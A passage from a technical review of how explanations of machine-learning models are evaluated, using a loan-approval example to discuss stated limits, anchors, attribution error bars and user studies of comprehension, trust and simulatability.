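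The best match for translucence is a requirement that Sokol and Flach call contextfulness. They want an explanation to come with conditions and comparisons, so that the explainee can tell whether it applies to one case, a group of similar cases or the whole model. Contextfulness is a little broader than translucence because it also includes how much each reason counts. They note that this is rarely clear from the order of the reasons.

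### Kinds of limit

Liao and colleagues mention ambiguity and a lack of generalisability as examples of limits. Explanations have at least four kinds:

| Kind of limit | What the explanation should show | Example from the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Region of validity | The cases for which it is true | "Savings don't matter" holds only while income exceeds savings |
| Uncertainty | How far off its numbers could be | An estimated Shapley value of 0.42 for income could be off by 0.06 |
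| Ambiguity | Which of several readings it intends | "Your income lowered your score" leaves open whose income the lender compared hers with |
| Unanswered questions | What it does not cover | A score of 0.6 for income does not tell her how much she must earn to qualify |

All four are limits of the explanation, separate from the model's own limits. An explanation of how the loan model scored someone can be exact even if the model is bad at predicting who repays.

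Sokol and Flach do not clearly separate the model's limits from the explanation's. They want each explanation to list its sources of uncertainty, and they include the model's confidence in its output because, they argue, a poor prediction usually leads to an uninformative explanation. But a developer investigating a wrong refusal needs an accurate explanation of that poor prediction. Another source on their list, an explainer's use of synthetic data, is a limit of the explanation itself. An explanation should distinguish the model's limits from its own, so that an applicant can tell whether to ask for a human decision or a better explanation.

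### Rules that state where they hold

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, have a region of validity built in. An anchor is a rule such as "if income is at least 1, the lender approves", together with two numbers:

precision = share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the case being explained

coverage = share of all inputs that satisfy the rule

The explainer finds the rule by trial and error:

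1. List simple conditions that are true of the case, such as "income is at least 1".
2. For each condition, generate altered inputs that satisfy it, run the model on them and estimate the precision.
3. Keep the most promising rules, add another condition to each and test them again, until some reach a chosen precision, such as 95%.
4. Of the rules that reach it, return the one with the highest coverage.

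Suppose the lender approves scores of at least 0.84, and each feature varies evenly and independently between 0.5 and 1.5. An applicant with an income of 1.2, savings of 0.8 and a credit history of 1 scores 1.02, so the lender approves her. These are some of the candidate rules:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 82% | 100% |
| Credit history is at least 1 | 92% | 50% |
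| Income is at least 1 | 97% | 50% |
| Income is at least 1.15 | 100% | 35% |

With a target of 95%, the explainer would choose "income is at least 1" from this list. The rule applies to half of all applicants and is wrong for 3% of them. The 3% have an income only slightly above 1, no larger savings and a poor credit history.

Both numbers depend on the inputs that the explainer generates. If credit histories ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 instead, the precision of the same rule would fall to 87%. A lender that quoted 97% without describing the applicants used to calculate it would be hiding that dependence.

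An anchor gives one set of conditions that is nearly always enough for approval, but there may be others. For example, someone with an income of 0.7 and savings of 1.5 would qualify if her credit history were typical, although the rule does not cover her.

### Error bars on attributions

An attribution usually gives each feature a single number, which looks exact even when the explainer estimated it from a small sample. Slack and colleagues proposed Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP in 2021 to show this uncertainty. These versions still alter the input, run the model and fit a weighted sum to the results, but they return a range of plausible values for each weight. They can also estimate how many more samples they need to make the range as narrow as the user wants.

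For the applicant with an income of 1.2, savings of 1 and a credit history of 0.5, two standard errors either side of the exact Shapley values with 10 random orders of the features gives a range of 0.23 to 0.61 for income and 0.11 to 0.49 for savings. These ranges overlap, so she cannot tell which feature ranks higher. With 1,000 orders, the ranges are 0.40 to 0.44 and 0.28 to 0.32, which do not overlap.

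An evaluator can check whether an explainer's error bars are accurate by running it many times on a model with known values and counting how often the error bars contain the correct value. 95% error bars should contain it in about 95% of runs. For a neural network, the evaluator can use the result from a very large sample in place of the known value.

Error bars that pass this test still show only how precisely the explainer calculated its numbers. The applicant's score would not change if she lost her savings, because her income is larger. But after 1,000 orders, she knows that her savings have a Shapley value of about 0.30, and she may wrongly conclude that losing them would lower her score by that much.

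Surrogates have a similar problem. If LIME fits a weighted sum to everyone within 0.1 of the applicant with an income of 1.01 and savings of 1, it gives income a weight of about 0.33 and savings about 0.27. A poor fit widens the error bars, but enough samples can make them as narrow as the user likes. Yet those weights do not describe the effect of a small change for anyone in the neighbourhood, because for each person either income or savings has an effect of 0.6 and the other has none.

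### Withholding poor explanations

An AI system can also decline to explain a case that it can't explain well. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, built a filter called REX that does this for feature attributions. When an explanation seems too poor, the system withholds both the explanation and the prediction, and a person decides the case. The procedure has four steps:

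1. Explain a set of predictions and compute the faithfulness and stability of each explanation.
2. Label each explanation as good or poor, using human judgements, computed measures or both.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the attribution scores and the two computed measures.
4. For each new case, show the prediction and its explanation only if the classifier's score reaches a threshold.

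The threshold can depend on how many cases people have time to decide, or on the share of poor explanations in the training data.

Stradiotti and colleagues first tested REX on five datasets with simulated human judgements. An explanation counted as good if it was outside the least faithful 10% and the least stable 10%, and if its scores matched what is known about which features should matter. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the filter scores a random good explanation above a random poor one, where 0.5 is chance. REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99, and beat every alternative on all five datasets. However, this comparison favoured REX, because its classifier was given the same faithfulness and stability values that helped determine the labels.

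One alternative was to withhold the cases in which the model was least confident, as existing systems often do. On data about whether people were asleep or awake, this scored 0.24, meaning that the model was usually more confident in a prediction with a poor explanation than in one with a good explanation. On two other datasets, confidence scored 0.58 and 0.62, only slightly better than chance. This is good evidence that a model's confidence cannot stand in for the quality of its explanations.

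In the second test, participants recruited for their knowledge of football saw 1,050 shots, each with a model's estimate of the probability of a goal and an attribution for that estimate. Five people rated each explanation, and the researchers labelled it poor if the average agreement was below 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. REX scored 0.64, which is better than chance but far from reliable. The best alternative scored 0.53, and the model's confidence scored 0.46.

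These ratings measured plausibility, meaning whether people agreed with an explanation. A filter trained on them will tend to withhold explanations that surprise people, including accurate ones that reveal a fault in the model. A filter trained only on computed faithfulness and stability would avoid this problem but inherit the weaknesses of those measures.

Withholding an explanation is also the least informative way to show its limits. The person learns that the system could not explain the case well, but not whether the explanation was unfaithful, unstable or merely unexpected.

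### Checking whether the stated limits are true

Translucence has no standard metric. Liao and colleagues described it as underexplored, even though the people they surveyed valued it highly. They specified only that a measure should test whether an explanation exposes its true limitations. This requires checking that the limits an explanation states are real and that it does not leave out important ones.

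The loan model shows how to run both. Take the claim "savings don't matter" for the applicant with an income of 1.01, savings of 1 and a credit history of 1. The evaluator generates similar applicants by varying income and savings evenly and independently by up to 0.1. For each one, she raises savings by a tiny amount and checks whether the score changes. The claim is true for about 55% of them, so the explanation has a serious limit that it does not state. She can then test different versions of the missing condition:

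| Stated condition | Applicants who meet it | Of these, claim is true for | Share of all true cases included |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| Savings are below 1 | 50% | 80% | 73% |
| Income exceeds savings | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Income exceeds savings by more than 0.1 | 15% | 100% | 28% |

The third column shows whether people can rely on the claim when the condition holds. The last column shows whether the condition is too strict. Requiring a gap of 0.1 makes the claim reliable, but it excludes most of the people for whom the claim is true, including the applicant. Only "income exceeds savings" scores perfectly in both columns.

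A good condition also makes the result depend less on the size of the neighbourhood. Without one, the claim is true for everyone within 0.005 of the applicant, 55% of people within 0.1 and 51% within 0.5. An evaluator who looked only at the smallest neighbourhood would find no limit. With the condition that income exceeds savings, the claim is true for everyone who meets the condition at every radius.

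The claim has to be precise enough to test. If "savings don't matter" means that an extra 0.05 in savings would not change the score, it is true for only 32% of applicants within 0.1, and for 58% of those whose income exceeds their savings. Some applicants in the latter group have savings so close to their income that the increase would push their savings above it, so the condition would have to be "income exceeds savings, even after the increase".

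For a neural network, the evaluator has no formula to confirm the condition, but she can run the model on inputs that satisfy it. If she tries 300 random inputs and the claim holds for all of them, she can be 95% confident that it fails for at most about 1% of such inputs. Random inputs may miss a small region where the claim fails badly, so she should also search for counterexamples, as researchers do when they attack heatmaps. The inputs should also be realistic, because nobody needs to know about failures on applicants who could not exist.

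A lender could make its explanations look translucent by printing a general disclaimer, such as "This explanation may not apply in other circumstances", in every letter. The disclaimer would always be true, but no applicant could use it to tell a reliable explanation from an unreliable one. If a lender prints warnings in only some letters, an evaluator can compare how often explanations fail with and without the warning. If the rates are the same, the warning doesn't help applicants identify unreliable explanations.

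### What people read into explanations

A true and well-chosen condition does not help an explainee who does not take it in. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. Its 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw explanations of models that predicted disease risk from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI).

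Each participant saw four kinds of explanation. A feature importance chart ranked the measurements by overall importance to the model. A decision surface mapped how the prediction for one person would change with two of the measurements. A counterfactual described a small change that would alter the prediction. The fourth explanation was the whole model, shown as an equation or a decision tree. The models were simple enough that all four explanations were completely faithful, so any mistakes came from how participants interpreted them.

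For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement was about something the explanation showed. The other was about something it left out, so the right answer was "cannot infer". For example, the importance chart did not show whether a higher BMI would raise or lower the predicted risk. Xuan and colleagues give some of the results directly, and their regression coefficients imply the approximate figures:

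| Explanation | Correct about what it shows | Correct about what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Whole model | 50% | about 27% |

For three of the four explanations, participants identified what was missing less often than the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. Participants who understood the content well were not significantly better at this than those who understood it badly.

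For feature importance and the whole model, participants who read too much into the explanation were also significantly more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". For statements about what the explanations did show, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly.

Xuan and colleagues link these results to the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002. People tend to think they understand how something works in much more depth than they do. Xuan and colleagues also cite a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people inferred how a model works in general from attributions for single cases. The loan applicant makes the same mistake when she tells her brother that savings don't count.

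They conclude that the easiest explanations to understand are also the most misleading, but their results only partly support this. Participants found the decision surface and the importance chart easiest, and over-read both more than the counterfactual. But they found the whole model hard to understand and still over-read it about as much as the two easy explanations, with no significant difference in the regression. The more secure result is that participants over-read counterfactuals less than the other three. With only four kinds of explanation, it is hard to say whether ease was the reason.

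Participants may also have avoided "cannot infer" because it felt like giving up. On average, they chose it for fewer than two of their eight statements. The figures above imply that they chose it for about 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong. The small difference suggests that participants were poor at telling what an explanation covered. It also means that some correct answers probably came from confused participants, which could have raised the score of a hard explanation such as the counterfactual. Future tests should report both rates.

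### Whether telling people about the limits helps

In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) doubt that it is enough to state what an explanation leaves out. An explanation leaves out too much to list, readers may not know how to apply such warnings, and a long list could overwhelm them. The paper proposes adding a second explanation that answers the question people are most likely to get wrong.

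For instance, a system might show a patient a counterfactual in which lower blood pressure and more exercise reduce her predicted risk of a heart attack. She may wrongly infer that these are the most important factors, so the system adds an attribution showing that cholesterol contributed most. From the attribution alone, she might have concluded that lowering her cholesterol would be enough, and the counterfactual corrects that.

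To choose such pairs, they propose measuring how much the second explanation adds:

information gain = information in the second explanation − information that both share

The best pair has a high gain but still some overlap, so that readers can connect the two. This is a useful way to think about the choice, but not yet a working metric. The paper suggests counting things such as features and new concepts, without giving a full procedure or measured values, and the researchers have not yet tested the pairs on people.

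Two explanations shown together can also miss the same thing. The rejected applicant has an income of 0.8, savings of 0.5 and a credit history of 0.7. A counterfactual could show that she would qualify with an income of 1.05. The gradient, (0.6, 0, 0.3), gives savings a score of 0. Together they suggest that savings can't help her, but savings of 1.05 would also have been enough. A short note on when savings start to count would help her more than the second explanation does.

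Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested the effect of disclosing limits. In their study, 418 people in the UK judged 15 predictions from a model that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the model, and a heatmap. Before starting, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw examples in which the model was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change both the prediction and the explanation.

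The researchers then compared participants' trust and their estimates of the model's accuracy with six measures of its actual performance. The group that learned about the limits differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six comparisons for trust in individual predictions and four of the six for estimated accuracy. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for how trusting participants already were.

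This is weak evidence that the disclosure itself worked. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same kinds of example without the warning, and Ventura and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups. Differences between the sets of 15 cases that people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, and the information given beforehand added about 3%. People's trust also did not become better calibrated as they worked through the cases.

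The study also mixed the two kinds of limit. The warning covered changes in the prediction, which are a weakness of the model, and changes in the heatmap, which may be a weakness of the explanation or may faithfully follow the model. All the outcomes concerned trust in the predictions, so the study would have missed it if participants learned that the heatmap was fragile without changing their view of the model's accuracy.

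A direct test of translucence would ask participants what they can infer from the explanation. An evaluator could tell one group that savings didn't matter for the applicant, and tell a second group that they didn't matter because her income was larger. The evaluator would then describe the brother, who has large savings and a small income, and ask both groups whether his savings count. The right answer is "cannot infer" for the first group and "yes" for the second. A third group could receive a complementary explanation instead of the condition, which is close to the comparison Xuan and colleagues plan next.

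## Measuring how people perceive and understand explanations

An applicant who reads that her savings didn't affect her score may not understand the statement, believe it, or know what to do next. Researchers treat these as failures of separate human-centred properties. An explanation is comprehensible if she can work out what it tells her about the model, and satisfying if she feels that she understands. It is actionable if it helps her decide what to do, and coherent if it fits what she already knows about lending. Coherence is close to plausibility, so a high coherence rating is not always good. Researchers often also measure trust, which is an attitude towards the model, because explanations can change it.

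*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) is a report on a seminar of XAI researchers at Dagstuhl in Germany. It distinguishes self-reported understanding, measured with questionnaires, from observed understanding, measured with tests. It recommends measuring both, because people can be wrong about how much they understand.

### Questionnaires

Respondents usually rate their agreement with a list of statements, often on a scale from 1 to 5. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues published the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), and studies such as *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) still use it. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019) introduced the System Causability Scale. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues introduced the XEQ Scale in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024). It covers a whole interaction, such as a conversation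 in which an applicant asks a chatbot several questions about the decision to refuse her.

| Property | Sample statement | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | "I understand this explanation of how the algorithm works" | Explanation Satisfaction |
| Satisfaction | "This explanation of how the algorithm works is satisfying" | Explanation Satisfaction |
| Trust | "The experience helped me build trust in the AI system" | XEQ |
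| Actionability | "The experience helped me make more informed decisions" | XEQ |
| Coherence | "I was able to use the explanations with my knowledge base" | System Causability |

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how well people feel they understand the system. They drew nine statements from the psychological literature and asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers how essential each one was. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, so the final scale omits it and has eight statements.

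They also reported Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of whether the statements in a scale belong together:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the k statements / variance of the total score)

Alpha is close to 1 if people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. The scale's alpha was 0.86, above the usual minimum of 0.7. But alpha doesn't show what the statements measure, because eight statements about how pleasant an explanation is could also have a high alpha.

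Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control, to test whether the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. This only weakly supports the scale, because the difference was only marginally significant and the bad explanations were sparse and partly wrong, which should have made them easy to spot. The average of 42.75 is also puzzling, because eight statements worth at most 5 points each cannot add up to more than 40.

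Wijekoon and colleagues tested their scale more thoroughly. They began with 40 statements, mostly from older scales, and kept 18 after revising the list and consulting 13 experts. Then 238 people used the scale to judge either a good or a deliberately poor version of an AI system that recommended university courses or assessed welfare applications. The good versions averaged 71 out of 90 and the poor ones 58. Alpha was 0.96, and when 35 students repeated the questionnaire four weeks later, the correlation between their two scores was 0.76. However, a classifier given one person's answers correctly identified which version they had used only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scale is therefore better for comparing groups than for judging one person's experience.

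The XEQ statements are meant to cover learning, usefulness for the task, fulfilment of the person's goals, and engagement, but a single factor accounted for most of the variation in people's answers. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) found the same problem in a study of 166 people, where ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99. This is probably a halo effect, in which people who like an explanation rate it highly on everything. The study kept the two ratings separate because the concepts are different, but at that correlation the second adds almost no information.

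The System Causability Scale has had less testing. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* illustrates it with one doctor's ratings, and *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) points out that its designers put brevity ahead of validity. This newer scale measures how well people understand the features a model uses. That is useful to know before designing an explanation, because a credit applicant who doesn't know what "credit utilisation" means will learn little from that feature's score.

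Trust is particularly hard to capture in a questionnaire. Stumpf and colleagues warn that the trust scale by Hoffman and colleagues tends to include concepts other than trust. They also distinguish trust from reliance, which means following a system's advice. A loan officer with a long queue may rely on a model she distrusts. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) observes that researchers have focused more on the trust people report than on the trust they demonstrate.

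### Tests of understanding

Behavioural tests have right and wrong answers. Suppose the loan model approves anyone who scores at least 0.84, and refuses an applicant with an income of 0.8, savings of 0.5 and a credit history of 0.7. The explanation is that the model counts the larger of her income and savings, along with her credit history.

| Test | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Did her savings affect her score? | No |
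| Forward simulation | Would the model approve someone with an income of 1.2, savings of 0.5 and a credit history of 0.7? | Yes, with a score of 0.93 |
| Counterfactual simulation | Would the model approve her if her savings rose to 0.7? | No, because her income would still be larger |
| Real task | Should the lender give her a loan? | Yes, if she would repay it |

Comprehension questions are the easiest to write, and Xuan and colleagues also used them to test whether people notice an explanation's limits. The two kinds of simulation test whether people can apply what they have learned to new cases. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes both, but in its harder version of counterfactual simulation, participants say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Only the last test measures whether the explanation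 improves decisions.

### From real tasks to computed stand-ins

Doshi-Velez and Kim arrange evaluations in three levels, from the most realistic to the cheapest:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and real tasks. Loan officers would decide on actual applications with and without explanations, and the lender would compare the results.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with people who are not experts. Members of the public could predict the model's decisions on invented applications.
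- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. A computed measure, such as the number of features in an explanation, stands in for how well people would understand it.

At the top level of evaluation, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the explainer with explanations written by people, a demanding standard that shows how much room for improvement remains. They consider computed proxies most appropriate after tests with people have shown that the type of explanation works, but also suggest them for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

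Compactness shows how hard it is to find a good stand-in. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term "cognitive chunks" for the units of information an evaluator would count, and point out that their size depends on the reader. A loan officer may think of "debt-to-income ratio" as one chunk, while an applicant has to keep track of two amounts and a division. The form of the explanation also matters, since one example of a past applicant can contain far more information than one feature. A list of ten conditions may also be easier to follow under two headings.

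Explanations also score better on a chunk count when they leave out the conditions under which they hold. "Your savings don't matter" is shorter than "your savings don't matter while your income is larger", but the shorter version misled the applicant's brother. A compactness score is only useful alongside some measure of what people understand from the explanation.

### One simulatability study from design to score

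Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, studied whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. Earlier studies had often asked participants to predict a model's output while showing them an explanation of that same output. This makes the test too easy because the explanation can reveal the answer. LIME, for instance, displays the model's predicted probability.

They used one model that judged whether film reviews were positive and another that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation. Four were LIME; anchors; prototypes, which compare the input with a similar known case; and decision boundaries, which show step by step how the input could change until the output flips. The fifth combined these four. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer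 science or statistics, and some took part twice.

The forward simulation test had four steps:

1. The participant studies 16 examples with the true answers and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. She predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. She studies the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. She predicts the model's output for the same new inputs again.

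score = accuracy in step 4 − accuracy in step 2

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Someone who improved from 20 to 24 correct predictions out of 32 would score 12.5 percentage points.

The models were right about 81% and 83% of the time, so a participant could have predicted their outputs well just by giving the correct answers. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing inputs on which the model was right half of the time. For the same reason, half of the edits changed the model's output.

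The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. The same answers appear twice, grouped first by type of data and then by type of test.

| Explanation | Reviews | Personal records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchors | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototypes | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundaries | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
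| All four combined | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant, LIME's on personal records and the prototypes' on the counterfactual test. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20, so even these are tentative. Most estimates have a margin of error of 8 to 12 points, so the study could also easily have missed a real improvement of 5 points.

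Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone. That goes slightly too far, because participants also saw the examples and the test inputs a second time. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much practice helped. Practice probably helped little, since four of the changes were negative.

In one example, the model judged a review beginning "A bittersweet film" to be positive, and the anchor for that judgement was the word "bittersweet". In the edited version, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and several other words changed, so the anchor no longer applied and didn't help the participants who saw it. Across all the explanations, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were correct.

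Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME and the combined explanations got the highest ratings, but higher ratings were not reliably associated with better predictions. For the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

Other simulation studies have had similarly modest results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one in which heatmaps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about images. The tests may be part of the problem. *We Can Measure XAI Explanations Better with Templates* (Dodge and Burnett, 2020) describes a study in which people predicted the moves of a game-playing AI. Nearly everyone got some moves right without an explanation, and almost nobody got certain others right even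 with one, so researchers could not use those moves to tell whether explanations help. Participants also saw only 14 decisions in a two-hour session, a very small sample of what such a system can do.

### Empty explanations

In a 1978 experiment, Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gives no information.

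Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea with an AI system in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used an app to plan meals. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw detailed ones, and ten saw empty, or "placebic", ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm".

| Explanations | Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Chose the recommended salad |
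|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Empty | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Detailed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues describe the results without testing them statistically because the groups were so small. All the participants had a background in IT, so inexperience with computers is unlikely to explain the effect. The detailed explanations were not faithful either, because the app was a mock-up with no algorithm.

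*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), a larger study, compared how satisfied people were with explanations and how well they performed. Its 189 participants chose the best age for someone to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. The right answers came from an online calculator, so participants were in effect learning to predict its output. They practised on ten cases and saw the right answers afterwards. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The third got useful ones, such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later". All three groups then did ten new cases without explanations.

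People who had seen useful explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those who saw empty explanations and 2.87 for those who saw none. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. On a second measure, a bonus that fell to zero for errors of four years or more, people who had seen useful explanations did better than both other groups. The abstract's claim that they significantly outperformed both groups in objective measures holds only for the bonus.

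The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, and people's satisfaction was almost uncorrelated with their errors. People would therefore have rated the empty explanations as highly as the useful ones on a questionnaire about the AI.

Shymanski and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, so the study provides little evidence about how well any automatic explainer would do. It also cannot separate understanding the calculator from understanding pensions, because the calculator's answer always counted as correct. Empty explanations do not always impress people, since those who received them here were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who received nothing.

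### When preferences and simpler tasks mislead

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a simulation test with a real decision in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. The question was always whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. A scripted "AI" answered it, wrongly in a quarter of cases, and explained its answer by either showing four photographs of similar plates or listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

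In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the real task, another 102 judged the food themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and explanations.

| Result | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
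| Real task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. In the real task, they preferred and trusted the ingredient list, although they caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. This is good evidence that preferences are a poor guide to performance. A repeat of both experiments produced the same main results.

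The evidence against the proxy task is more mixed. Its accuracy scores did not show a difference that mattered when the AI was wrong, but people doing the task happened to prefer the more useful explanation. The tasks also differed in more than realism, since only the proxy group knew the true fat content.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect the main reason is mental effort. Someone who has to predict the AI must study the explanation, while someone deciding about the food can skip it and accept the recommendation. A small follow-up supports this: when 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which made them pay attention, 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task.

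Overall, participants made correct decisions 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% when it also gave explanations. Even with explanations, they did no better than if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

### Why people cannot judge faithfulness by looking

People often overestimate how well they understand a model. In a study by Chromik and colleagues, summarised by Shymanski and colleagues, people who had seen explanations of single cases rated their own understanding lower after a test on the model, because they noticed some of the gaps just by trying to use what they knew.

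A test can correct someone's view of her own understanding, but she cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by examining it more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can only rate how plausible an explanation is. Even an expert in lending could not judge its faithfulness, because that depends on how the particular model works.

Experiments show that people can place too much trust in explanations and in the models they describe. Eiband and colleagues' participants trusted detailed explanations of an algorithm that did not exist. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias than when truthful ones revealed it. People can also trust a model too little. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*,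 found that participants underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A faithful explanation of a model that reasons in an unfamiliar way could have the same effect.

Simulation tests don't ask people for their opinions, but they detect a misunderstanding only if it changes people's predictions for the chosen inputs. If every test applicant has more income than savings, someone who believes that savings never count will predict every decision correctly. Stumpf and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as independent of human interpretation, and want researchers to check both faithfulness and stability before starting user studies.

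### Better designs

Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with uninformative ones as well as with none. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether an improvement in trust comes from the explanation's content or just from the presence of text. Stumpf and colleagues suggest comparing how well people think they understand with how well they actually do, by asking how confident they are in each answer. People who are 80% confident on average but only 50% correct are overconfident, and analysing each question separately shows where.

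For reliance, one of their suggestions is the switch rate. Participants decide for themselves, then see the system's recommendation and choose whether to change their answer. The rate is much more informative if the researcher separates good advice from bad. Suppose loan officers initially disagree with a model on 100 applications, and the model is right about 60 of them:

| Explanation | Switched when the model was right | Switched when it was wrong | Correct final decisions |
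|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 |
| A | 45 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 55 |
| B | 45 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 75 |

Explanation A has the highest overall switch rate, at 75%, but it makes the officers more willing to accept the model's advice whether or not it is right. Explanation B helps them tell good advice from bad. Deciding before seeing the recommendation makes people think harder, so the results may not apply to officers who see it straight away. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they decided first.

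Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on real tasks are expensive, and they hope for cheaper tests that predict results on real tasks. If they are right about mental effort, a cheaper test should at least let participants ignore the explanation.

Even a realistic study requires compromises. The Dagstuhl report outlines a study in which medical experts correct a model that classifies tumours, with a comparison group that sees no explanations. It recommends including about three model errors among 20 images, because more could quickly destroy the experts' trust. But 30 experts would then provide only about 90 cases in which the model was wrong, which is when a good explanation matters most.

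User studies can also miss rare faults that a computer could find. Dodge and Burnett examined explanations that justified a prediction by counting similar people in the training data. In one case, the model predicted that a defendant would reoffend, but the explanation showed that only 2 of 8 similar people had done so. Few participants would see such a self-refuting explanation. Dodge and Burnett measured how often these explanations occurred by generating explanations for the whole test set.

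*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) proposes testing the parts of an explanation system separately before testing the whole. Computed measures would check the explainer's output, and user studies would check how the system presents it. If an explanation has already passed a computed test of faithfulness, poor simulation results are more likely to come from its presentation.

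Sokol and Vogt also expect the approach to save work. They suggest that new methods for producing counterfactual explanations would need only computed checks, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. That seems too optimistic, since Xuan and colleagues found that people often misunderstand even completely faithful counterfactuals. Sokol and Vogt themselves argue that results depend heavily on who receives the explanation and why, so a lender would still need to test its letters on applicants.

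## Which properties matter for which use, and whether computed scores predict human results

An explainer can score well on faithfulness and badly on translucence, or the other way round. A lender choosing between explainers has to know which properties matter most for its purpose, and whether better scores would help the people who read the explanations.

### What people say they need

Liao and colleagues asked people how important 12 properties of explanations are for six uses. For a lender, the uses might be:

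- Debugging: a developer finds out why the loan model makes errors.
- Auditing: a regulator checks whether the model treats applicants fairly.
- Decision support: a loan officer decides whether to follow the model's recommendation.
- Domain learning: an economist studies who repays loans.
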